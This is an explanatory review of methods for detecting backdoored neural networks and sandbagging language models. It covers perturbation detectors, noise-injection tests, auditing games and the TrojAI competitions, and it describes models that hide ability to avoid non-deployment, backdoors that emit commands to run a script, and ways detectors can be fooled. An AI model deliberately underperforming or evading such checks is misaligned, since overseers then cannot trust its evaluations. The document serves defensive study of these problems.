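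The theory predicts that clean images of the attacker's target class will also keep their label, which would cause false alarms. This happened in the WaNet network, where IBD-PSC flagged 69.2% of these images, compared with 8.2% of other clean images. But in the patch network it flagged only 0.2% of them, because amplification moved them to other labels that were harder to learn. Hou and colleagues call this unexpected and leave it to future work.

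The detection results are strong all the same. Hou and colleagues tested four detectors against 13 attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Disturbance | Median AUC | Lowest AUC | Attacks with AUC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Blending in other images | 0.550 | 0.331 | 3 |
| SCALE-UP | Multiplying pixel values | 0.941 | 0.580 | 7 |
| TeCo | 15 kinds of corruption | 0.923 | 0.675 | 10 |
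| IBD-PSC | Amplifying normalisation layers | 0.986 | 0.939 | 13 |

The researchers also ran IBD-PSC on clean networks, five for each dataset. It wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of CIFAR-10 images, 6% to 7% of traffic signs and less than 0.4% of larger photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They suspect that the networks overfitted the traffic signs, which are simple pictures, so amplification didn't lower confidence as it should.

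### A fragile model with rigid inputs

A backdoored network can be fragile even though its answers to triggered inputs are rigid, because the fragility appears on inputs without the trigger. Tests that showed it, such as titration and worst-case neuron noise, used those inputs. Disturbing the network pushes many of them towards the attacker's label. The network already gives a triggered input that label, so the same push leaves its answer unchanged.

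Both effects come from the backdoor. In a clean network, amplification lowered confidence at almost the same rate for images with and without the trigger pattern. A tester can therefore judge the model by checking whether the predictions for clean inputs shift toward one label, and then judge a suspicious input by checking whether its prediction stays the same.

The pull towards one label can't be the whole explanation, because triggered images also kept their label on Tiny ImageNet, where most clean images moved to other labels. Another likely reason is that a strong trigger produces a wide gap between logits, as in the earlier example where the cat logit rose to 12.

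A model's predictions on triggered inputs resist change only while the trigger is intact. Dropout and amplification don't change the image, but blending or blurring it can erase the trigger, which stops the backdoor from working. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) uses both signs, with a score that rises if a model's detections vary too little when the context changes or too much when what is in focus changes.

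### Backdoors without a single target

In an all-to-all attack, triggered inputs don't share a target label. The label depends on what the image shows, so the network must recognise the image's content as well as the trigger. A perturbation that destroys the features of that content will also stop the network from predicting the label the attacker intended. The theory behind IBD-PSC doesn't apply either, because no single class has to include triggered images of every kind.

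Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) confirmed this problem in *FLARE*. Five of the six had also worked on IBD-PSC. They found that under all-to-all attacks, disturbing the pixels or the weights reduced confidence about as much for poisoned images as for clean ones. The same was true of untargeted attacks, in which the attacker gives poisoned images random labels so that the trigger causes errors without producing any particular answer.

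The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 training images that IBD-PSC caught, along with results for FLARE, the proposed alternative. The ranges cover eight attacks with one target and seven of each of the other kinds.

| Attack | IBD-PSC | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| One target | 99.98% to 100% | 98.1% to 100% |
| All-to-all | 7.6% to 35.0% | 95.8% to 100% |
| Untargeted | 3.0% to 9.0% | 80.5% to 100% |

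For one untargeted attack, IBD-PSC flagged 8.8% of poisoned images and 10.1% of clean ones. PSBD relies on the same assumption and would probably fail in the same way, but Li and colleagues tested it only on attacks with one target.

FLARE detects poisoned training images using activations rather than confidence. It collects the most unusual activation from every feature map in every hidden layer, sorts the images into two clusters by these values, and removes the tighter cluster. Its false positive rate was below 0.3% in all these tests. However, it needs a whole dataset in which poisoned images can form a cluster, so it can't check a single live input.

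Inspecting a model's weights can reveal a backdoor even if its triggered inputs look normal. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports that all-to-all backdoors leave anomalies in the last layer's weights for every class.

Other replies keep the check on inputs but drop the assumption that suspicious ones move less. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) covers models that turn text into pictures. It scales the cross-attention, the part through which the words influence the picture, and summarises the response as a vector $z(x)$. It flags a prompt if

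$$\lVert z(x) - c \rVert^2 > R^2 ,$$

where $c$ is the centre of the responses to clean prompts and $R$ is the radius of the region they occupy. A prompt that moves too much is as suspicious as one that moves too little. *DetectViT* (2026) examines the attention weights of image transformers and leaves the output alone. It uses one score for triggers that take over the attention completely and another for those that do so partially, and flags an image if either is too high.

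### Monitoring generated text

A language model's output can show rigidity even when the model isn't perturbed, because each new token is a chance for the text to change course. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that backdoored models produce the attacker's text with very high confidence from start to finish, a pattern they call "sequence lock". Normal text also contains nearly certain tokens, but sooner or later it reaches a point where several continuations are plausible.

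ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a top probability above 99%. Any token at or below that level resets the count to zero, and a count above 10 raises the alarm. The method needs only the top token's probability, which many commercial services provide, and adds almost no delay.

Wang and colleagues attribute sequence lock to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same target text and training makes three passes through the data, the model trains on that text 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times. Earlier research found that a model was very likely to reproduce a text appearing 359 times in its training data. This argument doesn't cover a backdoor that someone edits directly into the weights, although such a backdoor could still produce very confident output.

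The experiments used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and several kinds of trigger, including rare words, sentence structures and writing styles. The main target output was a command to download and run a script. ConfGuard caught nearly all the triggered outputs in most settings, with very few false alarms.

The test data were two sets of everyday questions and one set of general chat. False alarms could be more common when a model recites a software licence or writes standard code, since those also contain long predictable passages. A lower temperature would also produce longer runs of near-certain tokens.

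ConfGuard can also miss an attack that needs only a few tokens, such as a command to delete a folder. Even for a longer command, ConfGuard raises the alarm at the eleventh token, so an agent would have to wait for the check before running anything. A backdoor that switches off refusals may be harder to detect because its output varies with the request. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a version of ConfGuard with looser settings detected such backdoors once merging with another model had activated them, but found none while they were dormant.

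Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, get a signal from speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models. A small draft model proposes the next tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. If the draft model gives token $i$ probability $d_i$ and the large model gives it $t_i$, the usual procedure accepts a proposal with probability

$$\sum_i \min(d_i, t_i) ,$$

which is 1 minus the total variation between the two models. Suppose the total variation is 0.2 on normal text, so the large model accepts 80% of proposals. If a trigger then makes it 99% sure of a token to which the draft model gives only 1%, the acceptance rate for that token falls to 2% or less.

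SpecGuard checks for such changes and requires no extra model computation, because the server already compares the two models. Unlike ConfGuard, it doesn't depend on a long run of near-certain tokens. Wen and colleagues also show that an attacker must weaken the backdoor to suppress the signal. But the draft model must be clean. If the operator downloads both models from the same untrustworthy publisher, both may contain the same backdoor, and the draft model could predict the attacker's text.

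## Testing whether a language model is hiding ability

A test for sandbagging looks for ability that a model has but doesn't show, whereas a backdoor test looks for behaviour that somebody added. The tester adds noise to the model's weights and measures its accuracy rather than its confidence. Noise should make a model that isn't sandbagging less accurate, since a random change is more likely to damage what the model has learned than to improve it. If accuracy rises, the tester has reason to suspect sandbagging, because the noise may have disrupted whatever was suppressing the model's right answers.

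### The original experiments

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, introduced this test. They added Gaussian noise to the weights, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Above 0.01 the models became incoherent. They repeated this sweep with five random seeds and summarised it as an improvement ratio:

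$$\phi = \frac{\text{best accuracy at any noise level and seed}}{\text{accuracy without noise}} .$$

A model that rises from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5. One that only gets worse has a ratio of 1, because the sweep includes zero noise.

Most of the sandbaggers were ordinary models prompted to get the vast majority of questions wrong. Two others were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to act like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Password-locking works like a backdoor in reverse, because the trigger switches on the good behaviour.

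The most realistic case involved Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it to perform as well as possible, but also gave it a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. In the control condition, they gave it a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did badly.

The table gives some of the ratios. ARC contains school science questions, MMLU tests general knowledge, WMDP tests knowledge relevant to weapons, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. "Honest" means the same model given an ordinary prompt, the password or the control note.

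| Model | Task | Honest | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | ARC | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3-medium, prompted | ARC | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | MMLU | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, password-locked | GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, developer's note | GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Across all the models and tasks, the honest ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 and the sandbagging ratios from 1.18 to 10.29, a gap of only 0.04 between the two ranges. Tice and colleagues tested a small decision tree that used only the ratio, and it classified 96.2% of results correctly on models left out of its training.

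Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means that it scored below 10% without noise, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Guessing on four-option questions gets 25%, so noise that merely reduced the model to guessing would have given a ratio of at least 2.5 without recovering any ability. A score that far below chance already reveals the sandbagging, because a model has to identify the right answer to avoid it so reliably. For a model that starts below chance, the tester should check whether noise raises its accuracy clearly above chance.

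### The best of many runs

Tice and colleagues consider the gains distinctive enough that a tester doesn't need an honest model for comparison. That is doubtful, because the ratio divides the best of many runs by an ordinary one, and the best run tends to be lucky.

Suppose a model guesses on 100 four-option questions. It scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 100}$, or 4.3 percentage points. If the tester makes 50 independent runs, the best one averages about 35%. The improvement ratio is then near 1.4, even though the model is not hiding any ability and the noise has only reshuffled its guesses. With about 500 runs, the number in a full sweep with five seeds, the best would average about 39%, giving a ratio of more than 1.5.

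If a model's true accuracy is $a$, the test has $n$ questions and the tester makes $N$ runs, luck alone gives a ratio of roughly

$$1 + z_N \sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a\,n}} ,$$

where $z_N$ is the average highest value among $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 2.25 for 50 draws and 3.04 for 500. The bias therefore depends heavily on how well the model was doing before the noise. With 50 runs on 100 questions, it works out as follows:

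| True accuracy | Ratio from luck alone |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 1.22 |
| 90% | 1.07 |

The test compares sandbaggers, which score low, with honest models that score high. Their ratios would therefore differ somewhat even if noise had the same effect on both. An honest but weak model would also look more like a sandbagger than a strong honest model would.

These figures are roughly a worst case, because not every run in a sweep is a useful draw. Runs with very little noise give nearly the same answers as the original model, and runs with a lot of noise score poorly. Still, the bias could account for a ratio such as 1.18. It also affects a later experiment in which Tice and colleagues tried up to 100 noise draws and found that the best accuracy kept rising. The best of 100 can't be lower than the best of the first 50, so part of that rise was guaranteed.

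Mistral Large solved about 20 of 30 problems without noise, and two of the noisy versions solved all 30. Luck doesn't explain the perfect scores. If each problem had a two-thirds chance of success, a perfect score would come up about five times in a million runs, and a sweep of 500 runs would contain one only 0.3% of the time. Without noise, the model wrote in its reasoning that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, while the two versions with perfect scores didn't mention the note's incentives.

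To remove the bias, the tester picks the best noise level and seed on one set of questions, then compares the original model with that one noisy version on a second set that wasn't used in the sweep. The guessing model's lucky version scored 35% on the first set, but its expected score on the second is 25%. With 400 new questions, a guessing model would score at least 30% only about 1% of the time, so a score that high would be real evidence of an improvement.

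Running an honest model through the same number of noise draws is a weaker control. The table shows that it works only if the honest model starts at about the same accuracy as the suspect model. A tester with such a model would already know a good deal about what the suspect model should be able to do.

### Trained sandbaggers in an auditing game

A developer who wanted to fool an evaluator would more likely train a model to underperform than prompt it to, though prompting is convenient for experiments. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested detection methods on models trained this way. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

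Two of the five models were sandbaggers, which the red team had trained from Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B unless the input contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer system. Oak's "password" was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

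The three honest models were decoys. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

The blue team lost. It classified one of the five models correctly when it could only observe and prompt them, and two when it could also train them. Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

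Taylor and colleagues used low-rank noise, which is quicker to apply. The tester multiplies two thin random matrices and adds the product to the weights, as a LoRA adapter does, instead of drawing a separate random number for every weight. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, noise of rank 8 needs 65,536 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Tice and colleagues had also used this method for some of their models. On prompted sandbaggers, Taylor and colleagues got improvement ratios of about 2 with low-rank noise, much as in the original work.

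The signal nearly disappeared on Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where they were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.018$), but it was smaller than either group's spread (0.116 and 0.076). If those spreads are standard deviations and the ratios are normally distributed, the AUC is about 0.66, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Cedar and Oak were given the password and stopped sandbagging, noise often still raised their scores, though usually by a little less.

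One reason for the small ratios is that these sandbaggers had less hidden ability to recover. Cedar scored 75% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, and 90% with the password, so recovering all of its hidden ability would have given a ratio of only 1.2. The best noisy run reached 1.25, and the excess over the password score presumably includes some luck. On capture-the-flag exercises, however, the password raised Cedar's score from 31% to 58%, and noise recovered little of that larger gap.

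Taylor and colleagues also compared the ratio with how far each model had fallen below the original Llama on the same task. The correlation was 0.74, with a similar slope whether or not the model had its password. They concluded that adding noise detects under-elicitation, meaning any failure of a model to show what it can do, but doesn't distinguish deliberate underperformance from the effects of poor fine-tuning.

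That conclusion is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A low score without noise increases both the measured fall from the original and the ratio, because that score is the ratio's denominator. The fall and the ratio would therefore be correlated even if adding noise revealed no hidden ability.

### Noise compared with fine-tuning

The most effective method in the game was to train the suspect on a single correct demonstration. The blue team picked a question that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, answered reliably and the suspect didn't. They trained the suspect on one correct transcript for that question for up to 64 passes and kept the version that improved most on the whole task. The table shows some of the results, including a few from after the game. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions.

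| Model and task | Before | With password | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagging), BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar (sandbagging), capture-the-flag | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Oak (sandbagging), capture-the-flag | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Baobab (honest), GPQA Diamond | 55% | – | 65% |
| Yew (honest), GPQA Diamond | 26% | – | 35% |
| Maple (honest), tic-tac-toe | 5% | – | 59% |

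Training recovered everything the password did, and much more for Oak. It is clearly better than noise for measuring what a model can do, but less convincing as a detector, because honest models improved too. Yew's score on GPQA Diamond rose by a factor of 1.35, more than Cedar's 1.23 on BIG-Bench Hard. Maple's score at tic-tac-toe jumped because the computer opponent always played the same way, so the model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

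The other methods did worse. After reading transcripts, the blue team suspected all three honest models and cleared Cedar, whose mistakes looked just like those of the weak model it was imitating. Prompting for better performance often helped honest models at least as much as sandbaggers. Probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception, gave high scores for Cedar but not for Oak, and were also triggered by double negatives.

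Taylor and colleagues judge that noise might have approached the results of fine-tuning with great effort, but with false positives. Noise also needs many runs per task, which takes a lot of compute when each run is a long exercise with tools. They advise developers to train models on the task before evaluating them, which removes sandbagging whether or not anyone detects it. Unlike this training, noise doesn't require a good demonstration, which may not exist for open-ended research tasks.

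### Honest models that improve

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that random changes often improve a model that isn't hiding ability, contrary to the test's basic assumption. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, well inside the range used for the sandbagging test, to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. None of 500 noisy versions of the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, matched the original on GSM8K, but 64% of the noisy versions of the largest, with 32 billion, did as well as the original or better.

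RandOpt is a training method based on this. It tries thousands of random weight changes on 200 training questions, keeps the best 50 versions and combines their answers to the test questions by vote. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 58.8% to 76.4%, a ratio of 1.30, which is higher than the ratio for some of the models prompted to sandbag. Voting accounts for part of the gain, but keeping only the single best version also raised accuracy substantially.

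The test questions were separate from the ones used for selection, so the gain isn't due to the luck described earlier. But this test can't show why the model had room to improve.

Could these models have been sandbagging? Gan and Isola give three reasons to think not:

- RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo3-7B, whose training data and methods are public, so outsiders can check that nobody trained it to underperform.
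- Even very small models improved, and sandbagging is generally thought to require a larger one.
- RandOpt usually beat majority voting over repeated answers from the original model. If a model only sometimes withheld an answer it could give, such voting should have recovered it.

The evidence from OLMo is by far the best of these. In the earlier experiment, no noisy version of the smallest Qwen model matched the original on GSM8K, so that model's gains on GSM8K may have come mainly from voting. A majority vote would fail against a model that withheld the same answer every time, so the last argument rules out only inconsistent sandbagging.

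Better formatting explains much of the improvement. Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's gains for a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. On 19.0% of all questions, the original model had solved the problem but written the answer in the wrong format, and on another 12.3% it had got the answer wrong. A tester can account for the formatting gains by marking format leniently, or by checking whether the noisy model changed only its formatting.

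They also found that random changes tend to produce specialists, which do better on one task and worse on others. If a model sandbags on everything, noise that disrupts the sandbagging might instead improve its performance on many unrelated tasks at once, which would be unusual for an honest model. Looking for such broad improvement could be a further check, but it would need testing, and it wouldn't help with a model like Oak, which sandbags selectively.

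Some honest models don't improve when noise is added to their weights. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026; a different Gan), weight noise changed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by less than a point before accuracy suddenly collapsed. The model started at 90% on multiple-choice questions, so it had little formatting to fix and little room to improve. RandOpt also searches thousands of noise draws, so it finds improvements that a short sweep would miss.

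### Where the underperformance sits

Noise can reveal hidden ability only if it disrupts the underperformance before it damages the ability. How likely that is depends on where in the network the underperformance happens. Tan, Le and Williams-King studied this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, 2026). They made each model sandbag in four ways: by prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking, which is training that pushes a model's activations away from their normal values.

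In their account, the early layers detect that the model should underperform and record this along one direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. A later layer reads that direction and settles on an answer. To test this, they compared the average stream on 40 questions when the model was honest and when it was sandbagging. The difference between the averages gives the direction $v$. They then edited the stream $h$ at a single layer:

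$$h \mapsto h + (t - h \cdot v)\, v ,$$

where $t$ is the average honest value along $v$. If $h = (3, 4)$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $t = -2$, the edited stream is $(-2, 4)$. The sandbagging signal now has its honest value and everything else is unchanged.

The edit should work only after the last layer that writes the signal and before the model commits to an answer. Later layers would rewrite the signal after an earlier edit, and a later edit would leave the wrong answer in the rest of the residual stream. In one fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, signal writing peaked at layer 15, the answer began to form around layer 22, and the edit worked at layers 11 to 19, roughly the predicted range.

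Excluding the circuit-broken models, the edit succeeded in 28 of 33 cases and recovered a median of 96% of the lost accuracy. In one failure, the model was still writing the signal after it had started to settle on an answer. In another, both processes were spread over about fifteen layers. In the circuit-broken models, the edit failed at every layer because a band of layers had learned to rewrite the residual stream.

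These are targeted edits, so we can only infer what they imply for random noise. Adding noise to the activations looks unpromising. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and random noise typically puts only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or one sixty-fourth, of its length along any one direction. Noise strong enough to erase the signal would probably ruin the answer too. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a result consistent with this, from tests of auditors on three models trained to keep a secret. Adding noise to one layer's activations, at the best setting from a sweep, did not significantly help the auditors.

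Noise in the weights can recover the hidden ability in more ways, because it also disturbs the layers that detect the cue and write the signal. If a random draw weakens those layers, the later layers can answer normally. That would explain why most draws don't help and a few recover a lot. When many layers rewrite the stream, as in the circuit-broken models, a draw would have to disable all of them and still leave the ability intact, which seems much less likely.

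The account doesn't fully explain why noise worked so much better on prompted models than on Cedar and Oak. Tan and colleagues could repair fine-tuned models about as well as prompted ones, so training alone doesn't seem to hide the signal. Cedar and Oak had learned to imitate a weaker model rather than to give wrong answers, and a single direction may not account for that behavior.

An auditor couldn't simply use the edit in place of noise, because calculating $v$ requires examples of the same model answering honestly. Tan and colleagues also recovered the full ability of the password-locked models, even the circuit-broken ones, by inserting the stored attention data from a prompt with the password. A wrong password in the same format worked just as well.

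### Errors that favour one letter

Some sandbagging models can be detected without perturbing them. A model told to fail a multiple-choice test may favour certain letters instead of picking a plausible wrong answer each time.

Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave 2,000 ten-option questions to Llama-3-8B. When the model answered honestly, it used the letters about equally often, with a normalised entropy of 0.972 (1 is perfectly even). When told to sandbag, it chose E 51.2% of the time and the entropy fell to 0.681. Cacioli then rotated the options so that each letter stood for a different answer, and the model still chose E 49.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was E and 4.3% when it was A.

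Overall, the model scored 21.7% when sandbagging and 38.0% when honest. Guessing would get 10%, so a check for scores below chance would have missed the sandbagging, but counting how often the model chose each letter would have caught it. The pattern comes from a single model, because two others hardly followed the instruction to sandbag. Cacioli notes that the false positive rate is unknown. Other kinds of pressure in a prompt might also make a model favour one letter.

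Training can also make a model favour one letter in its wrong answers. Gan and colleagues trained a model to imitate a smaller one and adjusted the strength of the change to reach a chosen score. At the strongest settings, up to 97% of its new errors were the letter D. With Llama models, the most common wrong answer was A. In their comparison, no single letter made up more than 30% of any naturally weak model's errors.

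Most of the effect came from a nearly constant increase in the logit for D. At the ordinary setting, training had raised it by 1.14, which multiplies D's odds relative to any other letter by $e^{1.14}$, or about 3.1. Answers changed first on questions where the model was already unsure. When the researchers subtracted the average shift on questions they hadn't used to estimate that average, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%. But a developer who knows about this check can cancel the shift in advance, and counting the answer letters then reveals much less.

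### Use on current models

Tice and colleagues built a version of the noise test for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, so outside evaluators with access to a model's weights can run it with little extra work. The institute's researchers have since tried the method on Cedar and Oak, models they had trained for the purpose. Based on the results, they recommended fine-tuning instead. It is unclear whether any developer or government institute runs the noise test on current commercial models.

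## What the trojan detection competitions showed

Researchers often test a new detector on backdoors they planted themselves, which makes it easy to tune the detector to those models, even unintentionally. In a competition, somebody else plants the backdoors and keeps some of the models hidden. TrojAI, which Reese and colleagues describe, is the largest example. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began it in 2020, and NIST, the US standards institute, led the testing. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

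### How TrojAI tested detectors

Each round covered one kind of model. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones used text models, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models. NIST published a training set of clean and backdoored models for each round and kept a test set on its own servers. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST withheld the test models to prevent teams from studying them by hand, because the programme was meant to produce detectors that worked automatically.

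Each team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours, so teams could have learned something about the test set from their scores. NIST kept a third group of models, the holdout set, to check for this.

The organisers also tried to ensure that detectors couldn't succeed just by spotting badly trained models. They used only accurate models and made them reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a model nobody has tampered with. Many triggers worked only on one class of image, in one position or in one colour. A red patch, for example, might make the model mistake one traffic sign for another, while a blue patch did nothing. Other triggers recoloured the whole image like an Instagram filter, so a search for a small patch would miss them.

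The training sets shrank over time, from 1,000 models in the first round to 120 in a 2023 question-answering round and 12 in the first round on large language models. This made the later rounds more realistic, since someone who downloads a model rarely has hundreds of similar ones with known labels.

The scoring changed too. Detectors had to give a probability $p$ that each model had a backdoor, and at first NIST ranked them by cross entropy, which is the average over all models of a penalty of $-\ln p$ for a backdoored model and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a clean one. A detector that always answered 50% would score 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that.

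Cross entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a detector gives the right answer with 90% confidence on 19 models, but gives one clean model a 99.9% probability of having a backdoor. Its score is 0.45, which misses the target despite classifying 95% of the models correctly. If its probabilities were capped at 90%, it would score 0.22 and pass. Teams soon learned to apply such caps. In the second round, one detector had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross entropy of 6.19, far worse than guessing.

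NIST eventually made AUC the main score. AUC compares methods more fairly because it doesn't depend on how a detector scales its probabilities.

### Detecting backdoors from the weights

The most successful detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis trains a classifier on features computed from the weights of models known to be clean or trojaned, then applies it to the suspect model's weights without running the model.

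The team from ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley, computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the extremes and the singular values, and gave them to a standard classifier. A team led by the research institute SRI used histograms of the weights and singular values. The SRI-led team's classifier had an AUC ranging from 0.67 on PDF malware detectors to 0.98 on game-playing agents. On the malware detectors, which are small, the AUC rose to 0.80 when the team gave its classifier the raw weights instead.

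A third method is almost as simple as a classifier can be. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies it to TrojAI and to a separate contest. The method lists all of a model's weights in one long vector $T$ and estimates the probability of a backdoor as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(W \cdot T + b)}} ,$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$. Since there are far more weights than training models, the method first picks the 25 most informative weight matrices (or other blocks of weights), then the 1,000 individual weights within them that best separate clean models from backdoored ones.

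Picking weights this way would be risky without a hidden test set. Suppose a round has 144 clean and 144 backdoored training models, each with 10 million weights that have nothing to do with the backdoor. The AUC of a single weight would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.03. If the weights vary independently, the best 1,000 would all have AUCs of at least 0.63 or at most 0.37 on the training models by chance. A detector that combined them could seem to separate the two groups very well, yet do no better than chance on new models.

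### Models with a common starting point

Weight analysis is easier when all the models in a round are fine-tuned from the same base model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a weight in a given position has much the same function in every model. The detector can also subtract the base model's weights and use only the changes.

Models trained from scratch start with different random weights, and their neurons can end up in any order. If three weights are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3 in one network, an equivalent network might store them as 0.3, 0.8 and −0.1. A linear classifier that compares the weights position by position would treat them as different in all three places. Sorting turns both lists into −0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, but it also discards any information in the weights' positions.

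The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, used only models trained from random weights. Its organisers published 250 labelled models for each of four image tasks, half of them backdoored. The table compares how linear classifiers performed on these models and on fine-tuned models from TrojAI's eleventh round. The 2022 results come from labelled models that the researchers set aside, because the organisers never published the labels for the official test set.

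| Models | Starting weights | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, TrojAI | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, TrojAI | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, TrojAI | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

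Sorting helped with three of the four groups trained from scratch and hurt with all three fine-tuned groups, which is expected if neuron positions carry information only when the models share a starting point. The CIFAR-100 networks are an exception, because the unsorted classifier made no ranking errors on them. Some backdoors evidently leave a trace that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.

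TrojAI's organisers trained models from scratch whenever they could, partly to make weight analysis harder. This was too expensive for large language models, so they fine-tuned existing ones. Those rounds are realistic in this respect, since many models on public hubs are also fine-tunes.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the usual search is like that of Neural Cleanse. For each label $t$, it looks for the pixels $P$ and mask $M$ of a small patch that works on every image $x$:

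$$\min_{M,\,P}\ \sum_x L\big(f((1-M) \odot x + M \odot P),\ t\big) + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 .$$

The first term rewards patches that produce label $t$, and the second penalises large patches. If nine labels need patches of 60 to 100 pixels and the tenth needs a patch of only nine pixels, the tenth is probably an attacker's target.

Trigger inversion is also a perturbation test, because it searches for the most effective change to the input, much as BAN and adversarial neuron pruning do for neurons. It is much slower than a noise test, but it produces a candidate trigger that anyone can try on the model. Weight analysis gives only a probability, with no example of the model misbehaving.

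Much of the work in TrojAI aimed to make the search faster and more reliable. A team from Purdue University developed K-Arm, which divides its time among the labels according to how quickly their patches are shrinking. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. In one model, the attacker's label needed a larger patch than many others until the fifth round of the search, so a scanner that stopped early would have missed it.

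For text, Purdue's PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The search can adjust these probabilities smoothly, for example by raising "river" from 20% to 60%. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words, so it doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. It ranked first in two text rounds.

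A recovered trigger isn't always convincing evidence. In a separate 2024 contest on interpreting image classifiers, the organisers showed recovered triggers to 100 people and asked them to identify each one from eight options. For one entry, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face, but only 5% recognised a trigger with the texture of elephant skin, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

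### Results by round

In TrojAI's first eight rounds, which covered image classifiers and text models, the best trigger inversion detectors had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.95. The table shows the later detection rounds that Reese and colleagues give results for. The linear classifier's scores are for its basic version, without sorting.

| Round and kind of model | ICSI weight statistics | SRI weight histograms | Linear classifier | Trigger inversion and related methods |
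|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Text | – | 0.77 | – | 0.92 |
| 10: Object detection | – | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11: Image classification | – | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12: PDF malware | 0.99 | 0.67 | – | – |
| 13: Object detection | 0.75 | – | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: Game-playing agents | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: Question answering | 0.95 | – | 0.97 | – |
| 16: Game-playing agents | 0.95 | – | 0.89 | 1.00 |
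| 17: Android malware | 0.99 | – | – | 0.99 |
| 18: Network traffic | 0.72 | – | – | 0.71 |
| 19: Large language models | – | – | – | 1.00 |

The last column may somewhat overstate performance, since its results come from rounds in which Reese and colleagues judged that trigger inversion had performed acceptably. A dash there could mean that the method failed.

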